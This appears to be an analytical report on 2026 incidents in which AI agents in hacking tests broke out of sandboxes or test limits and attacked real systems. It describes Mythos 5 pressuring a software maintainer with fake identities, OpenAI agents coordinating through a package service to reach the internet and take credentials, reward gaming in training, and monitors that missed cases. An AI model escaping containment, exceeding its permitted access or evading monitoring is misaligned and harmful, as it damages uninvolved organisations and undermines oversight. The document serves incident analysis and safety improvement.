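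On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in a test where it had deliberately given agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this let them download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

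The same day, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular test environment, again because an invented target shared its name with a real domain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has said its models hacked real systems during testing too. In September, Google confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in that case.

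On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, bringing its total to seven runs. It had since searched about 481 million transcripts of what agents did and wrote, and found no other case as serious.

The table shows how long four of these cases went unnoticed. METR, in the first row, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Case | Began | Found | Gap | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
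| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | A security alert led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic |

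Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The cases did not come to light through victims' complaints.

AISI's test began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It could have postponed the test without building anything, although it had only four days to react. OpenAI's case was also different, because its agents had escaped from a sandbox, whereas AISI's were free to use the internet.

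### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file. Others found notes there and began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. On 5 and 6 July, the staff blocked the routes they knew about, and on 7 July they restarted the tests. The next day, agents reached the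 internet again by a new route, and three days later they were extracting credentials from Hugging Face.

A rule to act after the second failure would have been enough here, because people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and again in late June and early July. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Counting failures is of little use if each team keeps its own count. The July repair was also narrow, much like the software patches that blocked one way of reaching a flaw and left another open.

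OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which are models that read an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not yet cover these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates what its monitors could have done in June, because the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Still, extending a working monitor to more runs is usually much easier than building a new one.

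OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it disabled the test and at first cut off all outbound network access for this kind of work. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. Other changes took longer. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run or test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

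The company is also writing rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. This change probably needs the fewest resources, and it addresses the decision of 27 June most directly. If responders had stopped the run that day, they would have had two weeks to investigate before the break-in.

### What Anthropic built in April

Anthropic started a large security programme before it knew of any such incident. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running far more agents than its access controls were designed for.

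The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer. The teams reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on this, the cost at $100 an hour would be about $5 million, not counting the cost of delayed products.

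In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Some of these tasks were impossible or could be solved by cheating, and a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat elsewhere. In February, the company had discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. By spring, it was producing new environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, Anthropic rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It returned those to training only after repairing them.

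To see what the freeze might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. This supports the decision to fix the environments, but it doesn't show how much the April work improved the released models, because the experimental model trained on a concentrated set of known flaws.

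Anthropic says the work still missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Blocking outbound traffic by default would have prevented all four incidents, but that rule applied only to Anthropic's own clusters, and the tests ran in Irregular's environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

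Anthropic's April work was mainly meant to stop other dangers, such as the theft of model weights, so a lean programmer would be too harsh in saying that the company spent millions guarding against imagined failures and guessed wrong about where the real one would occur. When Anthropic later checked recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case in which a model had broken through to an outside system that was meant to be off limits, but it did find faulty settings that models had used.

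The gap makes sense if a company ranks its systems by what they contain, because a test environment full of invented data has nothing worth stealing and would rank near the bottom. But the risk came from what an agent could reach from that environment. The team with the deleted database could make the same mistake with its staging system, which contains only copies but may have a route to production.

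### What Anthropic added in a month

By 31 August, 39 days after it began its search, Anthropic had built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It had paused some training for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for training runs.

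Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices. Tests should normally run without internet access, and someone should verify this before each test. Testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the exercise can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor the run live. Anthropic resumed outside testing once these practices were in place.

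Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. In the incidents, the models were told they had no access when they did, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The prompt and the sandbox both failed because they depended on the same mistaken belief about the network.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, partly because the models had often written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its assessment. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself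 in the original run kept attacking in most of its replays. A diagnosis based on a single run can therefore lead to the wrong remedy, which supports the lean preference for more examples. Here, though, Anthropic could produce those examples in simulation without waiting for more victims.

### Repeats that nobody saw

When Anthropic began its search on 23 July, it knew of no such incident in its own tests, although one had occurred in January and another by April. A policy of waiting for a second failure before acting could not have worked, because Anthropic had not noticed either one.

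Reviewing a sample of transcripts makes this likely when failures are rare. If reviewers read a random share s of all runs, and k of the runs are bad, the chance that they read at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

The table applies this to six bad runs, the number in Anthropic's July report. Anthropic has not said what share it sampled, so the percentages are only illustrative. The last column gives the average number of bad runs that will have happened by the time reviewers read one.

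| Share of transcripts read | Chance of reading at least one of six bad runs | Bad runs up to the first one read, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 100 |
| 10% | 47% | 10 |
| 50% | 98% | 2 |

A team that reads 10 per cent of its transcripts and waits until it sees a second failure will, on average, have had 20 failures by then. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the six failures, it would need to read 39 per cent of its transcripts. These figures apply only to failures, such as a few wrongly edited customer records, that leave no other obvious trace.

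The threshold formula can account for this. If the team reads a share s of its runs for t years, it has in effect watched the agent for only s × t years, so reading 10 per cent of runs for a year counts as about five weeks of watching. In the earlier example with a $60,000 loss per failure, the team needed three failures in a year to justify its $100,000 check. If it reads only 10 per cent of runs, two observed failures are enough.

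Filtering transcripts before reading them can also improve the odds of finding incidents. Anthropic first ran a simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then examined the 9.2 million with such signs, about 2 per cent of the total, and the process found all four known incidents again.

The team could do the same with its log of about 52,000 runs a year. A search for any contact with production might narrow these to 2 per cent, or 1,040 runs. At five minutes each, engineers could read them for about $8,700 a year. Reading a random 10 per cent of all runs would cost about $43,000 and miss most of the bad ones. The search works only if the engineers know what sign to look for, so a small random sample is still useful for finding failures they have not thought of.

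Even a complete search of the selected records can miss relevant ones that were not selected. Anthropic's July review covered runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but not the January run. A reviewer can also misjudge the records it reads. When Anthropic tested its new written-reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the situation as not real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

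### Whether earlier building was warranted

Some of the missing safeguards cost very little. Before a test, someone could have tried to open a public web page from inside Irregular's environment. Suppose a company sets up 100 tests a year and each check takes an hour of staff time at $100 an hour. The checks would cost $10,000 a year. If a break-in at another organisation costs $500,000 in investigation, repairs and suspended work, the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one break-in every 50 years.

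Checking that a task can be solved might also have helped, because agents often went out of bounds when they were stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. In two of Anthropic's July incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its target. Testers can't always check that a task can be solved, since the hardest tasks are useful partly because nobody has solved them. They could still allow the agent to stop and report that it is stuck.

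Clearer instructions would also have taken little effort. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Adding ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. Instructions are also weaker protection than a closed connection.

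The companies also had warnings about how their models behaved. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same conduct in its system cards, which report each model's tests. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that ran without human knowledge. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, OpenAI had been warned after models escaped from test environments that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

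In the companies' defence, earlier models were less capable. Anthropic started running these tests in February 2025 with 40 exercises and a much weaker model. An agent that can barely solve an exercise is unlikely to do much damage outside it, so relying on a sealed sandbox alone was reasonable. AISI accepted open internet access for the same reason. There was also no public precedent. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes that incident as the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish by themselves.

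Anthropic also had few engineers to spare. It had already taken 150 off its products, and any engineer sent to inspect a partner's tests would have had to leave other security work. The system cards contain many other warnings that led to nothing as serious, and the relevant ones are easier to pick out in hindsight.

These arguments justify some delay in expensive work, such as rebuilding a research network on the assumption that an agent will find unknown flaws in it, but they don't excuse skipping the network check. Anyone whose only barrier is a sealed sandbox has all the more reason to check that it is sealed, and in Irregular's case nobody did. The arguments are also weaker for OpenAI after late May, because by then its staff had seen agents get round the limits on internet access.

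The reasoning that suited weaker models also needed to be reviewed as models improved. People could know that each new model was better at hacking than the last without predicting the Hugging Face break-in. A rule requiring a fresh decision for each new model, or once models reached a set level of hacking ability, would have made AISI reconsider its open connection before it tested Mythos 5.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

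One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and concludes that the risk was low as of July. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

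They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review also concerns the risk of catastrophes, so even if that risk is low, more break-ins like those of 2026 could happen.

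If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, Anthropic will have to show again that it is low each time it builds a stronger one. Better behaviour may not offset the greater damage a stronger model can do. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The researchers are unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside the simulation. If the rates do hold there, a newer model would do more harm overall than Mythos 5 once each of its failures caused more than about 2.7 times as much damage.
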